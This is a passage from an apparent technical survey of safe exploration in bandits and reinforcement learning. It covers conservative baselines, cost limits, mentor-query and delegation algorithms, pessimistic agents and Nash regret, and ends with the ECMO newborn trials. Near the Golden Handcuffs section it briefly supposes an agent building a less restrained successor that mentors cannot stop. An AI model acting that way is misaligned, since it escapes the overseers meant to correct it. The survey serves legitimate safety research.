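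The regret still grows as √T, but the learner may have to follow the baseline for a number of steps that also grows as √T. The proof assumes that every policy eventually reaches every state. This rules out traps, so the guarantee doesn't cover permanent damage. The bound also depends on the longest average time any policy takes to get from one state to another. For S = 100 states, A = 10 actions, α = 0.1 and a baseline that earns 0.5 per step, with both this time and the diameter equal to 50, one term in the limit on baseline steps is about 45 trillion, even without its logarithmic factor. The problem is much easier with fixed-length episodes, because each one starts afresh. The number of cautious episodes then grows only logarithmically.

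Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse with room for six items, where a manager decides each month how much to order. The best policy earned 0.603 per month and the baseline earned 0.565. Over 100 runs, CUCRL2 satisfied the constraint throughout the first 15,000 steps, while UCRL2 violated it much of the time when α was small. CUCRL2 learned more slowly than UCRL2, and its regret at first grew at the same rate as the baseline's. In these experiments, CUCRL2 kept updating its estimates of earlier policies, which improves performance but isn't covered by the regret proof.

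### Policies that are safe before learning starts

All of these methods allow high reward to compensate for harm. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) instead count harm separately, as a cost. The expected total cost of each episode, with later costs discounted, must stay below a limit d, however high the reward.

The SOOPER algorithm starts with a *policy prior*, a cautious policy obtained from earlier data or a simulator. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if it takes the action and then follows the prior. Suppose the cost limit d is 10 and the learner has incurred a cost of 6. If the estimated future cost is 3, it may take the action. If the estimate is 5, it follows the prior instead.

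SOOPER does its riskiest exploration in a model of the environment that it learns from data. A simulated run ends whenever the prior would have taken over in reality, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the prior would have earned. This encourages the learner to find policies that do better than the prior without needing it to take over.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the limit in every episode. They also bound its total regret, whereas some earlier methods guaranteed only a good policy at the end of training. The safety proof depends on several assumptions:

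- The prior must satisfy the cost limit in every environment that the designer considers plausible at the start.
- Similar states and actions must have similar effects, rewards and costs, and the designer must know how quickly these can change.
- The unknown dynamics must be smooth enough to learn from limited data, with a known limit on their complexity, and random disturbances must follow a bell curve.

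In experiments on two simulated benchmarks, RWRL and SafetyGym, SOOPER was safer and more effective than competing methods. Wendl and colleagues also tested it on physical hardware. The experiments show that the approach can work in practice, but because they used neural networks to model the environment, they can't confirm that the proof's assumptions held.

A separate cost limit can also allow rare disasters. With a limit of d = 10, an action that has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a cost of 5,000 adds only 5 to the expected cost. The limit applies to each episode, so total expected cost can keep growing across episodes.

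### What the baseline has to provide

An algorithm that uses a baseline to limit its losses can explore only if the user accepts doing worse than the baseline for a while. In Conservative UCB, α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the user is willing to give up. If α is 1/T over T rounds, the algorithm has to play the baseline T − 1 times before its first trial, so it can't explore until the last round. If the baseline earns nothing, as with abstaining, playing it never builds up reward to offset a loss, so the algorithm can't try any action that might lose reward.

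Each extra round of caution adds more regret when the baseline is poor, which is also when the user has the most to gain from learning quickly. If the baseline is almost as good as the best arm, playing it for thousands of rounds adds little regret, and there is little to gain from learning.

Above all, the baseline must be acceptable. The constraint guarantees only a fraction of what the baseline earns, so if the baseline is harmful, a learner can satisfy the constraint and still do almost all of the same harm. Old data can also overstate the baseline's reward. If the average reward has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4 without the designer's knowledge, and the promised reward is 0.45, each play of the baseline reduces the real budget by 0.05 while the algorithm records a gain of 0.05. The algorithm would then run new trials using budget it doesn't have.

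In problems with states, a baseline policy may be safe only in the situations where people normally use it. A cautious driving policy might have an excellent record on dry roads but never have been tried on ice. SOOPER addresses this by adding a penalty to its cost estimate wherever its model is uncertain. In the proof, this penalty is very large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a state described by 16 numbers, its weight includes a factor of 495, so the baseline may have to take over very often until the learner has gathered enough data.

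## Learning about dangerous actions without trying them

A baseline can keep a learner's total reward high without preventing the learner from trying an untested action that ends the run. Some researchers let the learner ask a *mentor*, such as a human supervisor, which action to take. The learner can then find out which actions are safe without trying the dangerous ones. This approach needs a stricter measure of success than sublinear regret, because the chance of surviving a run is the product of the chances of surviving each round.

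### Why sublinear regret isn't enough for survival

Suppose a learner's mistakes add a 1 percent risk of catastrophe to each of 10,000 rounds. If the reward in a round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, the learner loses 0.01 per round compared with a perfectly safe policy. Its total regret is 100, the square root of 10,000, but its chance of surviving all 10,000 rounds is 0.99 to the power of 10,000, or about e⁻¹⁰⁰.

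Longer runs make the conflict worse. With an added risk of 1/√T per round, average regret goes to zero as T grows, but so does the chance of survival, which is about e^(−√T).

| Added risk per round | Regret over 10,000 rounds | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | e⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 37% |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 | 99% |

Even a total regret of 1 means that catastrophe is more likely than not. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) therefore aim for *subconstant* regret, which means total regret that goes to zero as the horizon grows.

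This means that a learner preparing for a million rounds must take less total risk than one preparing for a thousand, so the algorithm uses the number of rounds, T, to decide how cautious to be. Regret doesn't shrink during a run, since a learner can't take back a risk.

### A learner that can ask for help

In Plaut and colleagues' model, the learner sees an input in each round and either acts on its own or asks a mentor what to do. If it asks, it learns which action the mentor would take and takes it. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run, and regret is the mentor's probability minus the learner's.

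The learner never observes these payoffs, just as a driver who gets home safely doesn't find out whether the risk of a crash was one in a thousand or one in a million. The learner's only feedback is the mentor's answers, so it needs some way to apply them to new inputs.

Plaut and colleagues assume *local generalisation*. If the mentor's action for an input x′ is used for another input x, the chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from that of the mentor's own action for x by at most

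L · ‖x − x′‖,

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the inputs and L is a constant. The mentor-free model of Liaw and Plaut makes a similar assumption about rewards, but there the learner has to test unfamiliar cases itself.

A follow-up paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), gives a medical example. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on two X-rays probably carry a similar risk of cancer if they are otherwise alike. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, size alone would be a poor measure of similarity, and the assumption would hold only under a measure that puts these two spots far apart.

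### Why occasional help can fail

Even with local generalisation, occasional help from a mentor isn't always enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of queries grows more slowly than T, worst-case expected regret goes to 1, the largest possible value. On the hardest problems, the learner is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is certain to survive. This is true even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the learner knows all of them in advance.

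The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and the other carries a small risk that is highest in the middle and falls to zero at the edges. The safe action can therefore change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation, and a query in one section gives no information about the others.

Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and at most 1,000 queries, and L = 1. The learner makes no queries in at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrongly in about half of these. A wrong action adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000, but the learner takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of survival is at most about 1 in 77,000.

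With 10,000 queries, the learner could ask once in every section, but its chance of surviving a problem with 100,000 sections would still be only about a third. The number of sections has to be well above the number of queries and well below the number of rounds. With a million sections, each mistake would do so little harm that even a learner that was always wrong would have at least a 61 percent chance of surviving.

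### When asking for help works

These problems are hard because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the learner knows a limited class of policies that includes the mentor's. For problems with two actions, they require one of two conditions:

- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, and the inputs are not too concentrated. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. "Brake if the obstacle is closer than some fixed distance" describes a class with VC dimension 1, since no policy in it brakes for the farther of two obstacles but not for the nearer one. The second part of the condition means that no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be if all inputs were equally likely.
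- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. The inputs can then be arbitrary. The braking rules don't meet this condition if distance is continuous, because an adversary can keep choosing distances for which the right action is still in doubt.

The algorithm first approximates the policy class with a finite set of policies and gives each policy a weight. It then repeats four steps each round. In these steps, n is the number of input dimensions and ε is a small number that depends on T.

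1. With probability 1/√(εT), it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that disagrees with the answer.
2. If it doesn't ask, it picks a policy at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action that policy recommends.
3. It searches its records for a similar input on which the mentor took the same action. If there is none within a distance of ε^(1/n), it asks the mentor and records the answer.
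4. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

The first two steps limit how often the learner's action differs from the mentor's. Apart from logarithms and properties of the policy class, this happens about εT times. The third step limits the harm from each difference. If the mentor took the same action on an input within ε^(1/n), local generalisation implies that the added risk is at most L · ε^(1/n). The difference between the two survival probabilities is at most the sum of these added risks, which is of order

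L · T · ε^(1 + 1/n).

Setting ε to T^(−2n/(2n+1)) makes the sum shrink like T^(−1/(2n+1)), while the number of queries grows like T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Total regret and the share of rounds with a query therefore both go to zero. Plaut and colleagues extend the result to more than two actions by learning a separate yes-or-no rule for each action.

With one-dimensional inputs and a million rounds, ε is 0.0001. If L = 1, the learner differs from the mentor about 100 times and adds a risk of at most 0.0001 each time, so its chance of survival falls by at most about 0.01. These figures leave out constants and logarithms. The logarithms alone raise the bound above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for a run of this length.

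The table includes the logarithms from the general theorem but sets L, the properties of the policy class and the hidden constant to 1.

| Dimensions of the input | Chance of a random query in each round, for a million rounds | Regret bound uninformative until about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3.5 million rounds |
| 2 | 25% | 7 × 10¹⁴ rounds |
| 10 | 72% | 3 × 10⁹⁸ rounds |

The learner may do much better than the bound guarantees, because it copies the mentor whenever it asks for help. But with ten dimensions, it does well mainly because the mentor chooses most of its actions.

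The algorithm doesn't need to know L, which makes it easier to use than methods that do. The user still needs L to judge the bound, because an L of 1,000 makes the bound a thousand times larger than an L of 1. Someone must also supply a reliable measure of distance between inputs. The follow-up paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which Plaut and colleagues describe as a major open problem. If the measure puts a dangerous input close to a safe one, the learner won't ask for help with the dangerous input.

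### Rewards and irreversible changes of state

A learner usually has goals besides survival, and its actions often affect which situations it faces later. The follow-up paper covers both concerns by considering MDPs in which some state changes are permanent and nobody resets the learner. Regret is the total reward the mentor would earn from the same starting state, minus the learner's total. If the learner enters a trap that the mentor would have avoided, every later round adds to its regret.

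Plaut and colleagues build their algorithm in three stages.

1. They start with a standard learner that sees the right answer after every round, and convert it into one that asks for the answer only in randomly chosen rounds.
2. They add the familiarity check, which makes the total added risk subconstant.
3. They prove that the same algorithm, without any changes, has low regret in an MDP.

In the third stage, "catastrophe" becomes a harmful change in which states the learner reaches. When the learner departs from the mentor's action in a familiar state, local generalisation limits how much the probabilities of the next state change. If these changes add up to R over the run, the learner's states differ from the mentor's with probability at most roughly R. Even if the learner then loses all the remaining reward, the expected loss is only about R · T. The exact bound is (T + 1) · R, so regret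 is sublinear if R goes to zero.

The guarantee for reward is weaker than the one for survival. Regret and the number of queries both grow like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. With one-dimensional states and a million rounds, this expression is about 32,000, so the bound would allow a 3 percent chance of losing all reward from the start. With ten dimensions, it is about 530,000, and the bound on average loss falls to 1 percent only after 10⁴⁴ rounds. The paper calls its bounds "only barely sublinear" when there are many dimensions.

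The learner uses only the mentor's answers and ignores any rewards it receives. It cannot discover that a different policy would earn more, so if the mentor is mediocre, the learner generally will be too.

### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

A learner that starts with a list of possible environments can eventually do better than its mentor. In Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the learner has N hypotheses about the environment and the mentor, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes how actions change the state and how often the mentor would take each action. Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor and makes two assumptions about it:

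- It never takes an action that reduces the best reward achievable in the long run.
- In every state, it takes a long-run optimal action with a probability above some p, which can be small.

Asking the mentor every time doesn't guarantee low regret. In a bandit problem, no single action does lasting damage, so even a mentor that chooses at random can meet both conditions. A learner that always followed this mentor would have linear regret.

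In the earlier example of two identical doors, one of which leads to a trap, the learner would have one hypothesis for each arrangement. It can't safely try either door, but if it delegates once and sees which door the mentor chooses, it can rule out the hypothesis that this door leads to the trap.

The full algorithm divides the run into intervals. At the start of each interval, the learner picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and begins to follow the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action. If one does, the learner delegates to the mentor instead. It updates its beliefs after every round and drops hypotheses whose probability falls below a threshold η.

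Dropping hypotheses lets the learner stop asking about remote possibilities, but it might drop the true hypothesis and then consider a fatal action safe. With N hypotheses and a threshold of η, the probability of dropping the true one is at most η(N − 1), or 9 percent for ten hypotheses and η = 0.01. A lower threshold reduces this risk but requires more delegation.

The learner delegates only when it can gain information from the mentor's choice, so it can't delegate forever. Each delegation reveals information of at least order ηp on average. The learner starts with an uncertainty of ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N / (ηp).

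Kosoy measures regret with discounted rewards, scaled so that the largest possible regret is 1. It is at most a constant times

(N⁶ · ln N · (1/p + A) · (τ + 1) · (1 − γ))^(1/4),

where A is the number of actions, γ is the discount factor and τ measures how costly a non-fatal mistake can be. The bound goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Without the scaling, regret grows like the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) to the power of 3/4, so it is sublinear.

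For ten hypotheses, p = 0.1, five actions and τ = 10, the bound is uninformative until the effective horizon reaches about 380 million steps, even if the constant is 1. Doubling the number of hypotheses makes that horizon more than 64 times longer. Real environments allow far more than ten hypotheses, and the theorem provides no guarantee if the true one isn't included.

The paper is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, a research programme aimed at turning AI alignment into precise questions about what an agent can provably learn. Traps are a central difficulty for the agenda because an advanced agent's worst mistakes may be permanent. Delegation allows a regret bound that holds even when traps exist, because the knowledge about them comes from the mentor's behaviour instead of the designer's assumptions.

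### Pessimism about unprecedented events

Other researchers allow a countably infinite class of possible environments, so the designer doesn't have to write a short list. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), the agent ranks its world models by probability and adds them to a set, most probable first, until the set accounts for more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across the set.

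The agent asks the mentor when a random draw from its beliefs suggests that the mentor would earn much more than the agent's worst case, or whenever that worst case is zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero.

The safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any such event E, consider a model that matches the true environment until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before E fit this model as well as they fit the true one. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model and expects no reward after causing E. It therefore prefers another action or, if none looks better, asks the mentor.

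The probability that the agent ever causes E before the mentor does is at most

(1 − β) / (c · w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the initial probability of the alternative model divided by w. Designers don't have to describe E, which makes the theorem unusually broad. But they also don't know c or w. If both are 0.001, reducing the risk to 1 percent requires β to be at least 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a while first, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

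The safety theorem concerns only who takes the last step. In another example from the paper, a mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, and heads earns more. The agent learns to favour heads. With probability 1, whatever the value of β, an observer who sees all the choices will eventually be 99 percent certain that they don't come from a fair coin. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the theorem implies that the mentor will almost certainly make the choice that brings the observer to that certainty, even though the agent's earlier choices produced the bias. In the same way, the agent's earlier actions could lead to a catastrophe in which the mentor takes the last step.

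The performance results also set no limit on how long the agent could do worse than the mentor before it catches up. Cohen and Hutter say they would have preferred finite bounds.

### An agent that imagines a very large loss

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proves a finite bound for a simpler design. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a large negative reward, −L, is possible. After a long period of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain and much to lose, by its own estimate, from trying a new scheme.

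The agent usually maximises its expected discounted reward, but a mentor takes over when the agent's best expected value falls to −1 or below, and also during random exploration. Exploration starts at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and lasts for a number of steps that grows with ln t. If there are several mentors, the agent picks one at random each time it explores.

The first theorem compares the agent with its best mentor. The agent's shortfall at each step is the value the mentor could achieve from the agent's current position, minus the agent's own value. The expected sum of the squared shortfalls grows no faster than T^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor, so the unsquared shortfalls can add up to order T^(5/6). Because the comparison starts from the agent's current position, the theorem doesn't show that the agent has avoided traps.

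Avoiding them is the purpose of the second theorem. Here the agent's beliefs cover every environment that a computer program can simulate, with more weight on shorter programs. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can recognise an event E. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for some constant C, the agent never causes E before a mentor does.

The agent can't rule out a program that imitates the real world until E happens and then gives a reward of −L forever. The easier E is to describe, the more probable such a program is. If its probability is 0.001 and L is 2,000, the expected value after E is at most 1 − 2,001 × 0.001, or just below −1. The agent would therefore hand control to a mentor before taking an action that would cause E.

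The two theorems pull in opposite directions, because a larger L covers more complicated catastrophes but weakens the performance bound. For a single mentor, the main term in that bound is

4(L + 2)² · T^(2/3) · ln(1/w),

where w is again the initial probability of the true environment. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits describes that environment, the discount factor is 0.99 and C is zero. For an event that takes 10 bits to recognise, the bound is uninformative until about 2.5 × 10²⁸ steps. For 20 bits, it takes about 3 × 10⁴⁶ steps. Each extra bit doubles L and makes this period about 64 times longer, and a program that recognised a real catastrophe would need far more than 20 bits.

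No computer can run the agent exactly, because it considers every possible program. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it, but they haven't tested this. They also acknowledge that the agent avoids good new events as readily as bad ones, so it can't achieve some things beyond its mentors' abilities. It might also build a successor that lacks its restraint and that a mentor might be unable to stop.

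### How safe the mentor has to be

All of these guarantees depend on the mentor, and researchers disagree about what a realistic mentor can do. In the survival model, regret compares the learner with the mentor, so low regret gives little assurance of safety if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per round has only a 0.005 percent chance of surviving a million rounds. Even a learner that causes a catastrophe immediately would then have regret of at most 0.005 percent.

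Plaut and colleagues accept this and argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they suggest it may be better not to build the application.

The mentor in delegative reinforcement learning can be less skilled, but it must never take a value-destroying action, which is a hard condition for a human to meet. The learner treats every action the mentor might take as safe, so if the mentor occasionally makes a fatal mistake, the learner may copy it.

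The condition is also a problem when a catastrophe is already approaching. Every delay then reduces long-run value, so a mentor that meets the condition must already be responding in the best possible way and hardly needs an AI system's help. A variant of delegative reinforcement learning relaxes the condition in dangerous states by allowing small losses of long-run value. In one example, the mentor can recognise a plan that would prevent the catastrophe but would take far too long to find it alone. The learner finds the plan much sooner and is likely to prevent the catastrophe.

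Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor who watches and steps in has to recognise a dangerous series of actions in time, whereas a mentor who acts only has to avoid starting one. But the mentor may lose this advantage when taking over halfway through. A driver who never skids may not know how to recover from a skid that someone else has started. Ebtekar and Cohen raise the same concern, noting that each mentor inherits the results of other policies' actions.

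### How much help the learner needs early on

A learner whose query rate goes to zero as T grows can still need constant supervision at first. In the algorithms for the survival model and for MDPs, the learner starts with no records, so every input is unfamiliar and it asks often until its records cover the inputs it meets. The rate of random queries depends on the total length of the run and doesn't fall during the run. A learner that starts by making them in 10 percent of rounds still does so at the end, so the mentor has to remain available throughout.

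The agent with the imagined loss depends on its mentors even more at the beginning. The safety theorem also covers events that have happened before, though its protection weakens each time they happen. "The agent takes an action" is a very simple event, so the theorem implies that the agent can't choose its own action until t · (log₂(t + 1))² exceeds L divided by a constant, where t is the step number. If L is about a million and the constant is 1, mentors choose every action for roughly the first 6,500 steps.

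Mentors may also have to step in for safety many times after that. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the expected number of steps on which the agent's value falls to −1 or below is at most

L · ln(1/w) / (1 − γ),

however long the run. For an L of 1,024 and the same 1,000-bit environment and discount factor, this limit is about 71 million.

Existing records could replace some of this supervision. Plaut and colleagues suggest giving the learner a set of the mentor's past decisions so that it would not have to ask about every kind of situation. How many questions this avoids would depend on whether the records include the unusual situations in which the learner most needs help.

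## Judging a regret bound for a real deployment

A regret bound does not specify what a unit of reward is worth or who loses it, so the same bound can be harmless in one deployment and unacceptable in another. A user can work out in seven steps what a bound permits.

1. Fix the horizon. Count the rounds that will really take place, and decide whether people who benefit after the run also count.
2. Insert the constants. Replace "of order √(KT)" with the theorem's full expression, including logarithms, the number of arms or states, and the gaps. If nobody knows the gaps, use a bound that doesn't depend on them.
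3. Compare the result with the most that any learner could lose, which in a bandit problem is T times the largest gap. If the bound is higher, it is uninformative, and the user needs other evidence.
4. Convert a unit of regret into harm, such as money, injuries or deaths, and check that the reward covers every outcome that matters.
5. Find the largest loss that a single action can cause. Ask whether later rewards can make up for it, and for whom.
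6. Ask how much regret varies between runs and who bears the early losses.
7. Check whether the algorithm learns in a simulator or in the world.

If the permitted losses are too high, the designer can add a baseline or a mentor, remove the riskiest actions, or decide not to let the algorithm learn in that setting.

### Sixteen clicks or sixteen patients

Suppose a learner has ten options (K) and 10,000 rounds (T), and each round ends in success or failure. The distribution-free lower bound, √(KT)/20, is then about 16, so no algorithm can guarantee expected regret below that on every such problem. The larger constant from later work raises the bound to about 40.

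These figures limit the guarantees possible for any algorithm. Judging a particular algorithm also requires an upper bound on its regret. For Exp3 tuned to this horizon, that bound is 2.63√(KT ln K), or about 1,262.

Whether a bound of 1,262 is informative depends on the gaps between the options' success rates. If one option always succeeds and another never does, a learner could lose 10,000, so the bound rules out most of the possible loss. If no gap is larger than 0.1, the learner could lose at most 1,000, so the bound adds nothing.

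In the problems used to prove the lower bound, nine options succeed half the time and the tenth succeeds about 50.8 percent of the time. The largest possible regret is 79, and choosing at random gives a regret of about 71. A learner would have a regret of 16 if it chose at random for the first 2,200 rounds and then always picked the best option.

The harm depends on what the options are.

| | Ten headlines, 10,000 visitors | Ten treatments, 10,000 patients |
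|---|---|---|
| Regret of 16 | 16 lost clicks | 16 more patients who fail to recover |
| Largest loss in one round | One click | One patient's recovery |
| Can later rounds make up for it? | Yes, the company can earn more clicks | Not for that patient |
| Who bears the early losses | The company | The first patients |

If a click earns 50 cents, a regret of 16 units costs the company 8 dollars, and even the Exp3 bound allows a loss of only about 630 dollars. If the illness is fatal, the same regret means 16 deaths, and the Exp3 bound allows 1,262. No ethics committee could approve a trial based on that bound alone.

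However, not all of the 16 deaths are harm done by the algorithm. Regret compares the learner with a doctor who already knows the best treatment, and no such doctor exists. A fair evaluation also compares the learner with what would happen without it. If doctors continued to choose among the ten treatments at random, about 71 more patients would die than under the best treatment.

The bounds also assume that one patient's death doesn't affect how well later patients can be treated, so they wouldn't cover a loss that closed the hospital.

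The figures of 16 and 1,262 are averages. The standard high-probability bound for UCB, which covers 99 percent of runs, is about 1,175 before multiplying by its constant factor.

### Giving more weight to patients who do badly

Ordinary regret doesn't distinguish a few severe losses from many small ones. *Fairness and Welfare Quantification for Regret in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Barman, Khan and colleagues, 2022) objects that a trial can have good average results even if it tests drugs carelessly on its first patients.

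They propose *Nash regret*, which replaces the average reward with the geometric mean:

μ* − (E₁ · E₂ · … · E_T)^(1/T).

Here μ* is the best treatment's average reward, and Eₜ is patient t's expected reward, averaged over everything that could happen earlier in the trial. The measure comes from economics, where Nash social welfare multiplies people's outcomes instead of adding them, so one very low value reduces the result much more than it would reduce an average.

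Suppose the best treatment cures 60 percent of patients. Of 10,000 patients, the first 100 receive a treatment that cures only 1 in 1,000, and the rest receive the best one. Average regret is 0.006 per patient, while Nash regret, which uses the geometric mean of the patients' expected cure rates instead of the arithmetic mean, is about 0.037. If even one patient were certain to receive a treatment that never worked, the geometric mean would be zero and Nash regret would be 0.6, its maximum.

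Ordinary UCB can have very high Nash regret. In an example by Barman and colleagues, one treatment always works and the other practically never does. UCB gives the useless treatment to at least ln T patients, which means at least ten in a trial of 10,000. Because the results of both treatments are almost certain, it is also almost certain in advance which patients in the queue will get the useless one, so their expected rewards are close to zero. Nash regret is then at least 1 − 1/T, which is 0.9999 in this trial.

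This result depends on a success rate far below that of any real treatment. If the inferior treatment worked 10 percent of the time and ten patients received it, Nash regret would be only about 0.002. Nash regret also depends on where zero is set on the reward scale. Adding 1 to every reward leaves ordinary regret unchanged, but in the example with 100 early patients it reduces Nash regret from 0.037 to about 0.007.

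Barman and colleagues keep Nash regret low by having the learner choose at random at first. Each early patient has a 1/K chance of getting the best treatment, so each one's expected reward is at least μ*/K. The learner then picks the treatment with the highest sum of observed average reward and a modified confidence radius. An improved version of the algorithm has Nash regret of order √(K ln T / T), which is close to the best possible rate even for ordinary regret per round. *Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (2025) proves that an exploration phase followed by ordinary UCB can also achieve a Nash regret bound.

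The constants rule out the basic version of the algorithm for the trial with ten treatments. Its random phase lasts 16√(KT ln T / ln K) rounds, or 10,119, so all 10,000 patients would receive a randomly chosen treatment. The proof gives no useful guarantee for such a trial with fewer than about 300,000 patients.

Nash regret can still hide a bad run, because it averages each patient's chance of recovery over all possible runs before taking the geometric mean across patients. Ghosh (2026), in *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, therefore calculates the geometric mean within each run and averages afterwards. Suppose one treatment always works and the other never does, and the learner chooses by coin toss for the first of 10,000 patients and correctly for the rest. Nash regret is only about 0.00007. Regret under Ghosh's measure is 0.5, because in half of all runs the first patient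 has no chance of recovery, which makes the geometric mean for that run zero.

Ghosh proves that if some arm may have an average reward of zero, no algorithm that might try every arm can reduce the stricter measure to zero on all problems. If every average is above some positive minimum, his algorithm achieves the same growth rate as Barman and colleagues' algorithm, and he also proves a bound for single runs. The algorithm's opening phase is also long, and with ten arms it can't end before about round 500,000.

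Barman and colleagues considered the run-by-run measure but preferred their own because they wanted to judge each patient's prospects before the trial. Ghosh replies that patients go through only one irreversible sequence of treatments. Barman and colleagues' measure suits a concern for giving each patient a fair chance beforehand, while the run-by-run measure suits a concern for the treatment patients actually receive.

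### Two trials in newborns

Doctors faced these questions in the 1980s when they tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in newborns with severe breathing failure. ECMO pumps a baby's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, which gives the lungs time to recover. *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure* (Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues, 1985) describes a trial at the University of Michigan. The researchers expected at least 80 percent of eligible infants to die under conventional treatment, and didn't want to withhold ECMO from half of them.

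The researchers therefore used an adaptive method called randomised play-the-winner. They started with an urn containing one ball for each treatment and drew a ball at random to choose the next infant's treatment. They then put the ball back and added another, for the same treatment if the infant survived and for the other treatment if the infant died.

The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second received conventional treatment and died, so the third had three-to-one odds of being assigned ECMO. The next eight infants were all assigned ECMO and survived, and randomisation stopped under a rule fixed in advance. Two more infants then received ECMO and survived.

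If ECMO always worked and conventional treatment never did, every infant would add an ECMO ball to the urn. The nth infant would then have a 1 in n + 1 chance of conventional treatment. On average, about two of the first ten infants would receive it, compared with five if a coin toss decided. In longer trials, this number would grow like ln n, as regret does under UCB1.

However, the comparison group can be tiny. Under the same assumptions, there was a 36 percent chance that at most one of the ten infants would receive conventional treatment. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three balls for each treatment. Starting with three of each would have reduced this chance to 13 percent. But on average, about three infants instead of two would have received conventional treatment, and under these assumptions they would all have died.

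Bartlett and colleagues concluded that ECMO improved survival. Because only one infant had received conventional treatment, their conclusion relied on the high death rate among earlier patients. *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit* (Ware, 1989) reports that critics also considered this infant the most severely ill in the trial. Another hospital had meanwhile reported that all 15 of its infants survived on modified conventional ventilation.

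"Survival" in the Michigan trial meant leaving hospital alive. Three of the eleven ECMO infants died later, and at least four children showed developmental delay or mild neurological problems. A regret calculation that gives each survivor a reward of 1 would leave out these outcomes.

Ware and his colleagues at two Harvard hospitals decided that this evidence didn't justify routine use of ECMO and ran a second trial. They assigned infants to the two treatments at random in balanced blocks of four until four infants had died in one group. After that, every infant received the other treatment. O'Rourke and colleagues (1989) published the medical results in *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation and conventional medical therapy in neonates*.

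| Trial | Conventional treatment | ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 1 infant, 1 death | 11 infants, no deaths before discharge |
| Harvard, randomised phase | 10 infants, 4 deaths | 9 infants, no deaths |
| Harvard, second phase | None | 20 infants, 1 death |

Survival rates in the Harvard trial differed by 37 percentage points. If that was the true gap, the regret from treating ten infants conventionally was about 3.7 deaths. By Ware's calculation, the true gap could have been as small as 13 points, which would make the regret 1.3 deaths.

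The Harvard design made the trade-off between deaths and evidence explicit. If ECMO raised survival from 20 to 80 percent, stopping after three deaths in a group would have given the trial a 55 percent chance of detecting the difference. The chance was 77 percent with the limit of four deaths that the trial used, and would have been 84 percent with a limit of five.

Some of Ware's colleagues argued that randomisation should have continued after the fourth death, because infants in the second phase had no comparison group treated at the same time. Ware defended the switch mainly on ethical grounds. Royall (1991), in *Ethics and Statistics in Randomized Clinical Trials*, rejected the view that only randomised trials can settle such disputes, and urged statisticians to give more weight to a doctor's duty to the individual patient. Consent was another issue, because both trials asked parents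 for it only if their baby had been assigned to ECMO.

Worrall (2008), in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine*, argues that these ethical questions depend on how one weighs the evidence. Someone who trusted the old death rates could conclude that the Michigan trial had already shown ECMO to be better and that the Harvard trial put ten infants at unnecessary risk, while a skeptic of those rates would see a promising but invasive treatment that had hardly been tested in a fair comparison.

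In 1996, the UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group still called the treatment's value controversial when it reported another trial in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*. The trial measured survival to the age of one without severe disability, which covers some of the later harm that survival to discharge leaves out.

The horizon for judging the Michigan design therefore extends beyond its twelve infants. The urn reduced losses within the trial, but the result left enough doubt that others ran further trials, in which more infants went without ECMO.

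### Old records and simulators

Designers can avoid some early losses by training an algorithm on old records or in a simulator before deployment. A record of past treatment can replace a new trial of that treatment, as long as the old patients resemble the new ones and doctors didn't choose treatments according to how ill the patients were.

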